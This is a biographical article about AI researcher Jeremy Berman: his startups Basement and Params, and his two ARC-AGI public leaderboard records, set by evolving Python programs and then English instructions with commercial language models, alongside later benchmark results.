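# Jeremy Berman: career and ARC-AGI leaderboard records

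## Education, startups and the turn to AI research

Jeremy Berman is an AI researcher who came to the field from software startups. He is known mainly for twice taking first place on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning that uses small coloured grids. When he first did so, in December 2024, he had worked in AI for about three months and was running a startup that sold calls with software engineers.

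In the winter of 2019 Berman went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator with Basement, a small social network. Another startup seems to have followed. He entered AI in about September 2024, set his first ARC-AGI record (53.6%) that December and set his second (29.4%, on a harder version of the test) in September 2025. On 27 September 2025 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)*, introduced him as a research scientist at Reflection AI, a company that develops language models. In 2026 the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, in *Why ARC Is Still One Of The Hardest Tests for AI*, interviewed him as a member of the founding team of humans&, which builds AI meant to understand people and work with them over the long term.

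### ARC-AGI and its two rankings

The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and a single rule turns every input grid into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most of the real ones, with letters for colours and dots for black cells:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
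B . .     B . .      . . .     . . R      . Y .     ? ? ?
. . .  →  B . .      . . R  →  . . R      . . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     B . .      . . .     . . R      G . .     ? ? ?
```

In the first example, a blue square becomes a blue column, and in the second, a red square becomes a red column, so the rule seems to be that a square fills its column. The test grid has two squares, which neither example does. Extending the rule to both turns the left column green and the middle one yellow, and leaves the right one black. Most people see this in seconds. The next puzzle will have a different rule, so remembering this one won't help a solver much.

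The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, the subject of Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), is interactive, and the player has to discover even the goal.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, keeps two rankings, and Berman set both of his records on the one it calls secondary, the public leaderboard ARC-AGI-Pub. Entries there may use the internet, so they can send the puzzles to a commercial model such as Anthropic's Claude. Berman listed the late-2024 rules in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*: 12 hours of computing, $10,000 of model calls per run, 500 puzzles, and no prize money. The prize contest runs separately on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and is closed to programs that call a company's model over the internet.

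The two rankings also use different puzzles. The organisers keep the fully private set for Kaggle, because a puzzle sent to a company's servers is no longer strictly secret. For the public leaderboard, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), they use 100 puzzles from a "semi-private" set, which is also unpublished. Berman wrote that 400 of the 500 puzzles were not on the internet, but he probably swapped the numbers, since the organisers count only 100 semi-private puzzles and report a separate score for the public ones.

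In 2024, the public leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times as much computing as Kaggle, yet the best scores were close, which surprised ARC Prize. The top Kaggle team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not release its code. The $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Berman's 53.6% on the public leaderboard appears roughly level with theirs, although the puzzles were different, and it won him no prize money. In 2025, ARC Prize named one of his papers a runner-up in its paper awards, which came with $2,500.

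Several machine learning terms come up constantly in Berman's work. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pre-training, the first stage, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. In an interview for the podcast network TWiT, printed in *Intelligent Machines 844 transcript* (2025), Berman called the result "a document completer" that will continue any page but has no concept of a user or an assistant. Post-training then makes the model useful, for example at following instructions. In reinforcement learning, usually counted as part of post-training, the model tries out answers and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers.

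### A master's degree, or most of one

Accounts differ on whether Berman completed a master's degree in computer science. In the November 2025 TWiT interview, host Leo Laporte told Berman that he had the degree. But Y Combinator's company profile of Basement has a one-line biography of him that reads "Dropped out of CS masters to work on Basement."

The profile is probably more reliable. Founders tend to supply such biographies themselves, and this one includes a reason and a rough date for leaving. In the same conversation, Laporte wrongly introduced Berman as a founder of Reflection AI and later named Chollet as a founder of the software company Zapier. Berman corrected him both times (the Zapier founder is Mike Knoop, Chollet's partner in ARC Prize). But Berman did not correct the remark about the degree, and he could have finished the degree after Basement closed. The safest statement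 is that he began a master's in computer science and left it for a startup.

Berman told Roko's Basilisk that he had studied reinforcement learning in college. Which college he attended is unknown. Y Combinator lists the University of Pennsylvania for his co-founder, Fernando Rojo, but no university for Berman, so placing him there too would be a guess.

The Jeremy Berman who founded Basement is probably the ARC-AGI record-holder, though other people share the name and the match is not proven. Laporte placed the record-holder in Y Combinator's winter 2019 batch, which included Basement. Basement's founder had also done graduate work in computer science.

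### Basement

Basement was a social network for close friends that limited each user to 20 friends. It appeared on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products, on 18 March 2019 (*Basement*, 2019). *Basement*, an article on the social-media news site WeRSM that retold a TechCrunch report, described an iPhone app with an ordinary feed and no filters, influencers or advertisements. Users could tag particular friends to narrow the audience of a post. Two people who had a friend in common but did not know each other would see each other's comments on that friend's posts without names. The app also offered a constant supply of popular memes, because the founders wanted to attract young people who already spent their time in group chats.

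The company planned to copy early WhatsApp's pricing, with a free year followed by a small subscription. The founders told TechCrunch that a network this small is harder to grow but sturdier once it has grown. It seems not to have got that far, and Y Combinator now lists the company, a team of two in New York, as inactive.

Berman's title at his company was founder. An automated summary of his Machine Learning Street Talk interview calls him a "former Y Combinator CTO", which would mean he had worked at the accelerator itself. Nothing else supports this, and the phrase is most likely a garbled reference to Y Combinator's funding of his company.

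### The startup without a name

Laporte counted two startups before Berman moved into research. Berman said one of them was doing well, was still around and had an office, and he told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk much the same about the last company he had worked with. He did not name the company either time. The description does not fit Basement, which is defunct. It also does not fit Params, which he was running in December 2024, because Params was new then and he was describing the time before he took up AI.

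The only lead on the name of Berman's second startup is Product Hunt, which lists the makers of Basement with their later affiliations and describes him as "Founder, inKind". An Austin company called inKind gives restaurants money up front in exchange for food and drink credit, which diners spend through its app. But Axios' *Five questions with InKind's Johann Moonesinghe* (2025) names Moonesinghe as the founder and chief executive and describes about ten years of restaurant financing. That would put the company's start well before Basement, so Berman is unlikely to have founded it. He may have joined later with a founder's title, or the listing may mean a different inKind. The listing alone is not enough to settle the startup's name, and his role there is also uncertain.

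### Params

Params is better documented because of Berman's first ARC-AGI record. ARC Prize announced the result on 18 December 2024, identifying him as co-founder and co-CEO of Params and describing the company as an "Intro.co" for GitHub. Intro is a marketplace for paid video calls with well-known experts, and GitHub is where most programmers keep their code. On Params, visitors could look through an engineer's project and then book a call with that engineer to get advice on their own project.

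For a while, nearly everyone who had just done well at ARC-AGI could be hired through Params, including Berman and the ARChitects, as could Chollet, who invented the benchmark. Berman's record also served as a demonstration of the product, because he put his code on Params and posted the write-up of his method on the company's site. His later statements about his motives suggest that he didn't do the work as marketing, though it suited that purpose well.

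ARC Prize did not name the other chief executive, and it is unclear what became of Params. Nine months later, Berman was working for Reflection AI.

### Why AI, and when

On 5 November 2025, Berman told TWiT that he had been in the AI field for "about a year and two months". That means he started around September 2024, roughly three months before he held a record in it.

One influence on Berman was a book by Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who devised the Graffiti handwriting system for Palm's pocket computers and later turned to neuroscience. Laporte and Berman did not give the title, but it is almost certainly *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which appears in the reference list for the Machine Learning Street Talk interview that the site VoiceRank reproduces.

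Hawkins argues that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of some 150,000 columns of cells, all built on nearly the same plan. In his account, each column learns its own models of things in the world through movement. As a finger runs over a coffee cup, a column tracks what the finger feels and where on the cup it is, using what Hawkins calls a reference frame, a sort of map grid fixed to the object. Thousands of columns learn overlapping models of the same cup, and something like a vote among them produces the single cup that a person perceives. Hawkins thinks abstract thought uses the same mechanism, with ideas in place of locations. He concludes that the AI of his day was not really intelligent, because it had no such models and could not go on learning as it moved through the world.

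Berman seems to have taken a conviction from the book more than a technique. His ARC-AGI programs run on commercial language models and borrow from genetic algorithms, and nothing in them resembles a cortical column. He told Laporte that reading Hawkins gave him a sense of the stakes of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. If people could work it out, he said, "it will be the most important thing that we do". By general intelligence he means roughly the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, including ones the training data did not cover.

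Berman gave Roko's Basilisk a somewhat different account. He said that he had always been fascinated by how people think and learn, that he knew reinforcement learning from college, and that "it immediately clicked" when he saw it applied to language models. Both accounts can be true, but he may have made the connection a little later than September. He told Laporte that his "light bulb moment" about reinforcement learning came when an OpenAI reasoning model overtook his first record, two weeks after he had set it. If so, reinforcement learning is a better explanation for where he went next than for why he started.

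Berman was also drawn to the puzzles themselves. He told TWiT that he became interested because children could score 85 to 100% on the original version, while the best language models of late 2024 were getting 4 to 6%. He remembered the models' scores as lower than they were, although people were still far ahead. In December 2024 he had put people at 85% and the best language models at 18%, and ARC Prize gave a score of 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model he used, when run on its own.

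Berman explained the gap by saying that the models had absorbed the internet without learning to think for themselves. The puzzles were new, so the models had no answers to recall. He compared them to "stochastic parrots", a phrase that critics use for systems that recombine text without understanding it. He was describing the models of that time, and systems have since improved. Y Combinator's *Confluence Labs* reports that the startup's system scored 97.9% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at about $12 a puzzle.

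In the autumn of 2024, it was unclear how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the way people used them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% on the public leaderboard and described his method in a blog post. After reading it, Berman began to wonder whether the models already had the understanding that the puzzles required, and would produce the right answer if somebody "poked and prodded" them enough.

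## The December 2024 record: evolving Python programs

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman called the program behind his first record his first AI research project. It grew out of Ryan Greenblatt's entry, which held the public leaderboard record at 43%. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes about six days of work by Greenblatt with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. He asked the model for short Python programs that would turn each input grid into its output, rather than for the answer grid itself. He collected thousands of these programs and kept the ones that got every example right.

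For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs from scratch. Greenblatt then picked the 12 most promising failures, showed the model what each had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. This solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles. The 43% score came from the unpublished semi-private puzzles, and that entry used 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

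Repair helped more than Greenblatt had expected. It raised his score on the public sample from 37% to 50%, and he estimated that reaching 50% without it would have taken about 100,000 fresh programs. He ran only one round of repairs but said that more might help, and Berman's method consists largely of running more rounds.

Berman also borrowed much of the prompt from Greenblatt. He used one of Greenblatt's instructions to reason step by step, with a few tweaks, and found that the exact wording hardly mattered. Like Greenblatt, he gave the model each grid in several formats: its dimensions, an image, a drawing in text characters and a nested list of numbers. The repetition was useful because models of the time read grids badly. Greenblatt had found that GPT-4o could not reliably identify the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12.

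Berman credited Greenblatt with the idea of putting one worked example in the prompt, but Greenblatt's prompts contained several. Berman tried two and three examples but got the best results with one. He kept a second example for a different kind of puzzle, apparently because Greenblatt had used separate prompts for puzzles where the grid changes size and puzzles where it doesn't.

### How the programs evolve

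Berman called his method evolutionary test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computing a system does when answering a question, as opposed to during training. The evolutionary part comes from genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select the best candidate solutions and vary them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes Python functions, each a guess at the puzzle's rule. Berman's program runs every function on the puzzle's example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs provided. It ranks the functions by how many example grids they get completely right, and counts the correct cells in the grids they get wrong.

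The invented puzzle shown earlier, in which a coloured square fills its column, illustrates this. Suppose one function extends each square downwards only. It solves the first example, where the blue square is already at the top. In the second, the red square is in the middle row, so the function leaves the cell above it black and gets eight of the nine cells right. Another function, which always draws a blue column on the left, also solves the first example but gets only three cells right in the second. Both functions have solved one grid, and the cell count ranks the downward one higher, which is sensible because it is nearly right.

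Counting whole grids first also prevents a function that does nothing from ranking too high. A function that returns the input unchanged gets seven of nine cells right in both examples, but it solves neither grid, so it ranks below the other two.

The best functions become parents. Each goes into a revision prompt, from which Claude writes several new versions, and the program scores those in the same way. Berman illustrated the process with these numbers:

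| Generation | Parents | New functions per parent | New functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

That makes 80 functions. The program picks the best two of all 80, whichever generation they came from, and runs them on the test grid. ARC-AGI allows two attempts per puzzle, so the two functions have to give different answers.

The second attempt is useful because a function can pass every example and still be wrong. In the invented puzzle, a function that fills only the column of the first square it finds would solve both examples but fail the test, which has two squares.

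### Pooled revision

Selecting only the top scorers can discard ideas needed to solve the puzzle. Berman imagined a puzzle with three examples, where 30 functions solve the first two and only one function solves the third. If the program takes the ten best functions as parents, all ten come from the group of 30. They probably share the same misunderstanding, and the function that solved the third example is dropped. Later rounds may then keep refining an approach that cannot work.

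He addressed this with pooled revision, in which the program prompts Claude with several functions and instructions to write a new one that combines their strengths. For each example that has been solved, the prompt includes at least one function that solved it. In the imagined case, the prompt would include the odd function and some of the 30, and Claude might find a rule that covers all three examples.

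Berman used both pooled and ordinary prompts. Pooled prompts are longer, so they cost more, and he found that models attend less to long prompts. If a pooled prompt costs twice as much and improves accuracy by only 30%, running the ordinary prompt twice may be better.

Berman's entry first generated 50 functions, which were enough for some easy puzzles. If none of the 50 solved every example, it generated 200 more. It then ran two tracks. One track revised functions individually, producing ten offspring from each of ten parents in the first round and five offspring from each of five parents in each of the next two rounds. The other revised pools of functions over two rounds, producing five new functions from each pool.

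Berman reported up to 500 functions and 31 prompts per puzzle. He did not say how many pools each round had, but five would account for all the prompts: one to start, 20 for single parents and ten for pools. That would give 450 functions, so 500 looks like a round upper figure. Both figures are less than a quarter of the 2,048 programs in Greenblatt's entry.

### The score

Berman announced the record on 6 December 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, list it with the other results on the public leaderboard:

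| Entry | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| MIT and Cornell team | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |
| OpenAI o1-preview alone | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o alone | 5% | 9% |

The second column helps detect overfitting, where a program suits the puzzles its makers could see better than new ones. Anyone can tune a program to the public puzzles, so the organisers treat a gap of more than ten points between the two scores as a sign of overfitting. Berman's gap is about five points, while the MIT and Cornell team's is about 15.

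That team first trained its model on 400,000 artificial puzzles. It then used test-time training, which meant training the model a little further on each puzzle's own examples before asking for an answer. Berman did not train Claude and relied only on prompts.

It is hard to say how much of the 53.6% is due to evolution. The same model scored 14% when it had one try at the answer, so writing, checking and revising programs clearly helped a great deal. The comparison with Greenblatt is harder to interpret because Berman changed both the method and the model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own did better than GPT-4o. Luck also affects a score on 100 puzzles. Greenblatt put the standard error of his own 100-puzzle result at five points. If Berman's score has a similar error, his six-point lead over the MIT and Cornell team could partly be chance.

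The record was for the public leaderboard only. Berman's program could not enter that year's prize contest, where MindsAI had the best score, 55.5% on the private set.

Chollet and colleagues were not convinced that language models had made program search much better. They noted that the 2020 contest entries, which used brute-force search without language models, would together have solved 49% of the private set. They also noted that any search scores higher with more computing, so a score means little unless you know how much computing it used. They estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. Berman's result is interesting partly because he scored higher than Greenblatt with fewer programs.

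### One generation or four

Berman had only a few thousand dollars of credits from Anthropic for his experiments, and by his own account he arrived at the design through "trial and error (and vibes)". He ran one larger test of whether several generations are better than one. It used 60 of the public training puzzles, which are easier than the ones on the leaderboard, and allowed 200 calls to Claude per puzzle. One version wrote all 200 functions in a single generation, and the other wrote 50 in each of four generations.

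The single-generation version solved 42 puzzles and the four-generation version solved 45. Berman wrote that this confirmed his intuition, but a gap of three puzzles is weak evidence. At best, the four-generation version solved everything the other did, plus three more. Even then, if the two versions were equally good, all three differences would favour the same version one time in four by chance. If each version solved some puzzles that the other missed, the evidence is weaker still.

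Berman also reported that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but this figure overstates how much revision helped. The first 50 functions solved 26 puzzles, and the 150 revisions added 19. The other version's first 50 functions presumably also solved about 26, so its remaining 150 added about 16 without any revision.

Greenblatt's jump from 37% to 50% is better evidence that revision helps, though it came from a single round. Berman's reason for wanting more rounds is plausible. In several puzzles that only the four-generation version solved, the single-generation version had produced many functions that were wrong by one or two cells, and revision is good at fixing such errors. He also thought that too many generations would leave each one too small to turn up new ideas.

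He thought he could also make the program better by dropping lines of descent that had stopped improving, or by using several models, since GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes solved a puzzle more efficiently than Claude. He also thought there was a reasonable chance of solving ARC-AGI by training Claude on 10,000 correct solutions, many of which his program could supply.

### Guessing and deduction

Berman came away from the project with a low opinion of how language models reason. He distinguished deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, from induction, in which past experience makes a conclusion likely. For example, if all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, it follows by deduction that Socrates is mortal. An inductive argument would be that Socrates will probably die before 110 if everyone so far has.

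He argued that language models can only do the second. They learn by predicting the next word, so they learn what tends to sound right, which is often correct. A parrot that lives in a courthouse, he wrote, will repeat more true statements than one that lives in a madhouse. Asking a model to reason step by step helps because it then imitates somebody deducing. His evidence was the text Claude wrote alongside its programs, which was full of claims that were plainly false or did not follow from what came before.

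The evidence shows that Claude reasoned badly about these puzzles, but not that no language model could deduce, because how a system learns doesn't determine what it ends up doing. Children also learn much of their logic from examples. Greenblatt drew a more generous conclusion from very similar results. He argued that picking the best of a few thousand random Python programs would never solve a puzzle, so the model's guesses must already be close to the rule. He took this as a sign that the model learns something from the examples in its prompt, though much less than a person would.

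Berman saw two ways in which models that only guess might still lead to artificial general intelligence. First, their imitation of deduction could become so good that the difference stopped mattering. His test for this was whether a model given only what people knew before 1905 could discover special relativity. Second, search could substitute for deduction, with the model making many guesses and something else picking out the good ones.

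His own program did the second, and he thought it worked because ARC-AGI answers are easy to check. Claude guesses a rule, and running the function shows for certain whether the rule fits the examples. Most questions have no such test. One could train another model to judge whether a long argument is sound, but Berman thought the judge would be guessing too. A judge good enough for general intelligence, he wrote, might itself have to be generally intelligent. He concluded that test-time compute was probably not enough on its own and that a new architecture might be needed. He had partly revised this view by the time of his second record.

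### Predicting concepts

For the new architecture, he suggested training models to predict concepts instead of words. He argued that before saying "the cat sat on the mat", a person already has the cat, the mat and their arrangement in mind, and could express that idea in many different sentences. Training rewards a language model for predicting the exact words, so any concepts it forms are only a by-product.

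He took the idea from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. The ordinary image models Berman had in mind learn by reconstructing a picture pixel by pixel. JEPA uses a network called an encoder to turn the visible part of a picture into a list of numbers that describes its content. A second network predicts the numbers for the hidden part, rather than its pixels, and training compares this prediction with the numbers an encoder produces from the actual hidden part.

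For text, Berman proposed using existing language models to mark the stretches that express a concept. Training would hide those stretches and have the new model predict their numerical descriptions from the surrounding text. He hoped that predicting how concepts relate would teach the model the necessary connections between them that deduction depends on. It is hard to see why it would, since predicting a hidden concept from its surroundings is still learning from past patterns, which by his own definition is induction.

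He did start on it. SuperX, a site that archives posts from X, has one from Berman's account dated 23 December 2024 that announces LANG-JEPA, "a new language model architecture I'm working on". The post credits LeCun and makes the same contrast between concepts and words as the essay, so LANG-JEPA almost certainly followed from the essay, and the code under that name that people attribute to Berman is very likely his. No results from it seem to have appeared.

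The profile on the same account lists beatgig.com as a company Berman co-founded, which makes it a much better candidate than inKind for the startup he didn't name in interviews.

### Two weeks at the top

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after Berman's announcement, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles. That run was within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so it took first place. With about 172 times as much compute, o3 reached 87.5%.

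In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but noted that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles and that ARC Prize had not tested one without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. The cost of the tested version is uncertain. Berman later gave it as $200 per puzzle, while ARC Prize now gives $26 for the cheaper run. ARC Prize has changed the prices behind its estimate more than once, so Berman was probably using an earlier figure.

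ARC Prize didn't know how o3 worked, but speculated that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning in ordinary language, using some kind of evaluator to pick the promising ones. If so, o3 worked somewhat like Berman's program, but instead of checking its guesses with Python, it relied on the kind of evaluator that Berman had doubted could work.

In the TWiT interview almost a year later, Berman said that the model that beat him was o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. This must be a slip by him or an error in the automatic transcript. OpenAI had released the full o1 the day before his announcement, and o1-preview had scored only 18%. In a September 2025 post, Berman named the o3 preview instead.

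Berman said he was convinced by reinforcement learning at that point, and it was close to what he had already built. His program had Claude try many answers and kept the best, but it didn't train Claude on them, so Claude was no better at the next puzzle. His earlier suggestion to train Claude on the program's correct solutions was a step toward reinforcement learning.

The change of direction was probably slower than he made it sound. He announced LANG-JEPA three days after the o3 result. On 15 January 2025 he posted on X that "we're building" a new architecture at Ndea, a company Chollet had just announced. The architecture would combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules, as a computer program does. By September he had been training large models with reinforcement learning.

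## The September 2025 record: evolving instructions in English

For his second record, Berman used the same evolutionary loop as for his first, but he evolved written instructions instead of Python programs. He made the change because ARC-AGI-2 had harder puzzles, and he found that their rules would often have needed long, brittle Python code. He had Grok-4, a reasoning language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, describe each rule in plain English.

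Most people could immediately follow an invented rule such as "Find the shape that doesn't match the others and slide it until it touches the biggest one." The English sentence leaves the details to the reader, but a Python function would first have to define what counts as a shape, including whether two squares that meet only at a corner belong together. It would then have to compare the shapes by colour, size and outline to find the odd one, and work out which way to slide it.

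In Berman's program, the reader is also Grok-4. To score an instruction, the program gives it to a separate Grok-4 call with the input grid from one of the puzzle's examples, as if that grid were the test. It then compares the model's answer with the correct output. As in 2024, the score depends on how many examples the model solves, with partial credit for correct cells.

This makes the scores less reliable. A Python function gives the same output every time, but a model can misapply a correct instruction, so a good rule may score poorly. A vague instruction may also pass because the model happened to fill the gaps correctly on the examples, though it could fill them differently on the test grid.

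### Forty instructions

Berman settled on three stages, and the program stops early if any instruction solves every example:

| Stage | What the model sees | Prompts | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | the puzzle's examples | 30 | 30 |
| Individual revision | one of the five best instructions and its mistakes | 5 | 5 |
| Pooled revision | the five best instructions together | 1 | 5 |

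That makes at most 40 instructions from 36 prompts, the totals Berman gives. Scoring all 40 takes another 120 calls to Grok-4 if a puzzle has three examples and the program tries each instruction once on each. Running 40 Python functions instead would have cost almost nothing.

For an individual revision, the model gets the instruction, the grids it led to, the correct grids, and a text drawing that marks the differences. In the invented puzzle from earlier, where a coloured square fills its column, suppose the instruction was "extend each square down to the bottom edge". The second example would produce something like this, with an X for the wrong cell:

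```
Model's answer     Correct answer     Difference
. . .              . . R              . . X
. . R              . . R              . . .
. . R              . . R              . . .
```

The mistake is easy to see, and a revised instruction would probably tell the reader to extend the square upwards as well.

Berman found that pooled revision often didn't work better, even though it gives the model more information. Reasoning models write a lot while they think, and on many puzzles a prompt with more than two instructions pushed the model past its length limit, so the response stalled. Even when everything fit, the extra material sometimes made the model lose focus, as in 2024. His final design still pools five instructions. He may have accepted the risk because this stage runs only when the other two have failed.

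The 2025 program makes far fewer revisions than its predecessor. The 2024 version could write about 200 revised functions per puzzle over several rounds, while only ten of the new version's 40 instructions are revisions. This may be partly because Grok-4 already revises its ideas as it thinks. ARC Prize (2025) describes a reasoning model's long chain of thought as a kind of refinement, in which the model explores an idea, checks it and tries again. Berman did not report how many puzzles each stage solved, so it is unclear how much the ten revised instructions helped.

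A reader commented on Berman's post that the method was "eerily similar" to GEPA, a technique published that July for evolving the prompts given to language models. The two are similar because Berman's instructions for Grok-4 are also prompts. ARC Prize thinks such tools could extend the approach well beyond grid puzzles, as long as there is a way to check the answers.

### The scores, and a rival in Python

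The program scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was about 25%. According to Berman, the best language model without a search program scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2. By that figure, Grok-4 on its own scored at most 16%, so his program added at least 13 points.

He also called his ARC-AGI-1 result 25 times as efficient as the o3 preview that had broken his first record. He based this on a cost of $200 per puzzle for o3, which gives a ratio of about 24. With ARC Prize's current estimate of $26, the ratio is about three. His entry was more accurate, and cheaper by either estimate, but it used a model from the following year.

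Eric Pang submitted a similar entry within days of Berman's. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-2 it cost $3.97 per puzzle, less than half of what Berman paid per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1. Pang's program also evolved its solutions, but wrote them in Python. According to ARC Prize, it built a library of reusable code and used it to guide its search.

Pang's result weakens Berman's case for English. Berman wrote that the Python strategy "hits a wall" on ARC-AGI-2, yet Pang's Python entry also beat the previous best. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles, so the 3.4 points between the two entries amount to about four puzzles, which could easily be luck. English may still be the better language for these rules, but a fair test would change only the language.

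Berman also wrote that smart people can get every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle right. The official human score of 100% means that at least two of the people tested solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved them all. The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that ARC Prize's technical paper implies a human score of about 53%. On that measure, Berman's program did a little over half as well as people.

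### Whose model, and which prize

Berman used Grok-4 for the entry and says he submitted it before he joined Reflection AI. TWiT's written summary of its interview with him wrongly credits the score to Reflection's models. Those models could hardly have been responsible. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the company's Beam 1.0, tested in October 2026, at 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are lower than Berman's from a year earlier, although Beam ran without a search program.

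A second error is the claim that Berman "won ARC". Roko's Basilisk, for example, credits him with winning "the ARC challenge two years in a row". He came first on the public leaderboard both times, but other people won the prize contests. The 2025 contest on Kaggle drew 1,455 teams, and the top one, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. That score is hard to compare directly with Berman's 29.4% because the contest had tighter rules.

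His award that year was a $2,500 runner-up prize for the paper *From Parrots to Von Neumanns*. It was one of five runners-up from 90 submissions, as was Pang's paper. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize for a network with only 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The paper that took second place had more in common with Berman's work. In 2024 he had suggested training Claude on the correct solutions his program found. Julien Pourcel and colleagues did something similar with openly available models. Their system searches for programs, trains its language model on the records of its own searches, then searches again. It scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

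Methods of this general kind were widespread by then. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop, which improves a solution step by step using feedback, the defining theme of 2025. ARC Prize used Berman's and Pang's entries as its first two examples.

### After the record

Berman's second record lasted about two months. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 without a search program, at $0.81 per puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A company's new reasoning model had also beaten his first record.

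But search programs remained useful with the newer models. The startup Poetiq used a refinement loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about $30 per puzzle. In December, Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The 75% was on the public puzzles, which a model may have seen in training, so it isn't directly comparable to the 54%.

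By late 2026 the best models had nearly finished both grid tests. These are some of the scores from ARC Prize's results page, with Berman's for comparison:

| Entry | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
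| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Berman, September 2025 | 79.6% | 29.4% | – |

The top three have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, as do two other Gemini 4 models. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles.

The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while a provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 70.3% and 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the standard harness with 81.2%. These models probably scored lower on the standard harness largely because they lacked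 memory of their earlier reasoning.

Entries in the prize contest have caught up too. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with Yi-Chia Chen in first place at 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Even a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal, which is more than Berman got from Grok-4 fifteen months earlier. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

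### Dead reasoning zones

Berman's second entry also changed his mind about how language models reason. In 2024 he thought they could only guess at what sounds right, and that general intelligence might need a new architecture. By September 2025 he thought the existing architecture could learn to reason properly, but that training so far had taught reasoning in the wrong form.

Berman started from more than 100,000 records of reasoning models writing instructions that were obviously false. A model would think for 20 minutes, then confidently describe a shape as symmetrical when it clearly wasn't, and it still couldn't recognize the error when corrected. He called the parts of a network where logic fails in this way "dead reasoning zones". People have gaps in their knowledge, he argued, but they carry their logic into new subjects, so a logical economist who learns to code becomes a logical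 programmer.

Berman thought these zones exist because models learn to reason separately in each subject they are trained on, such as mathematics or code. In his view, the circuits that do the reasoning are fused with those that hold the subject matter. He accepted that some of the skill carries over, for instance from mathematics to economics, but thought most models never master logic itself.

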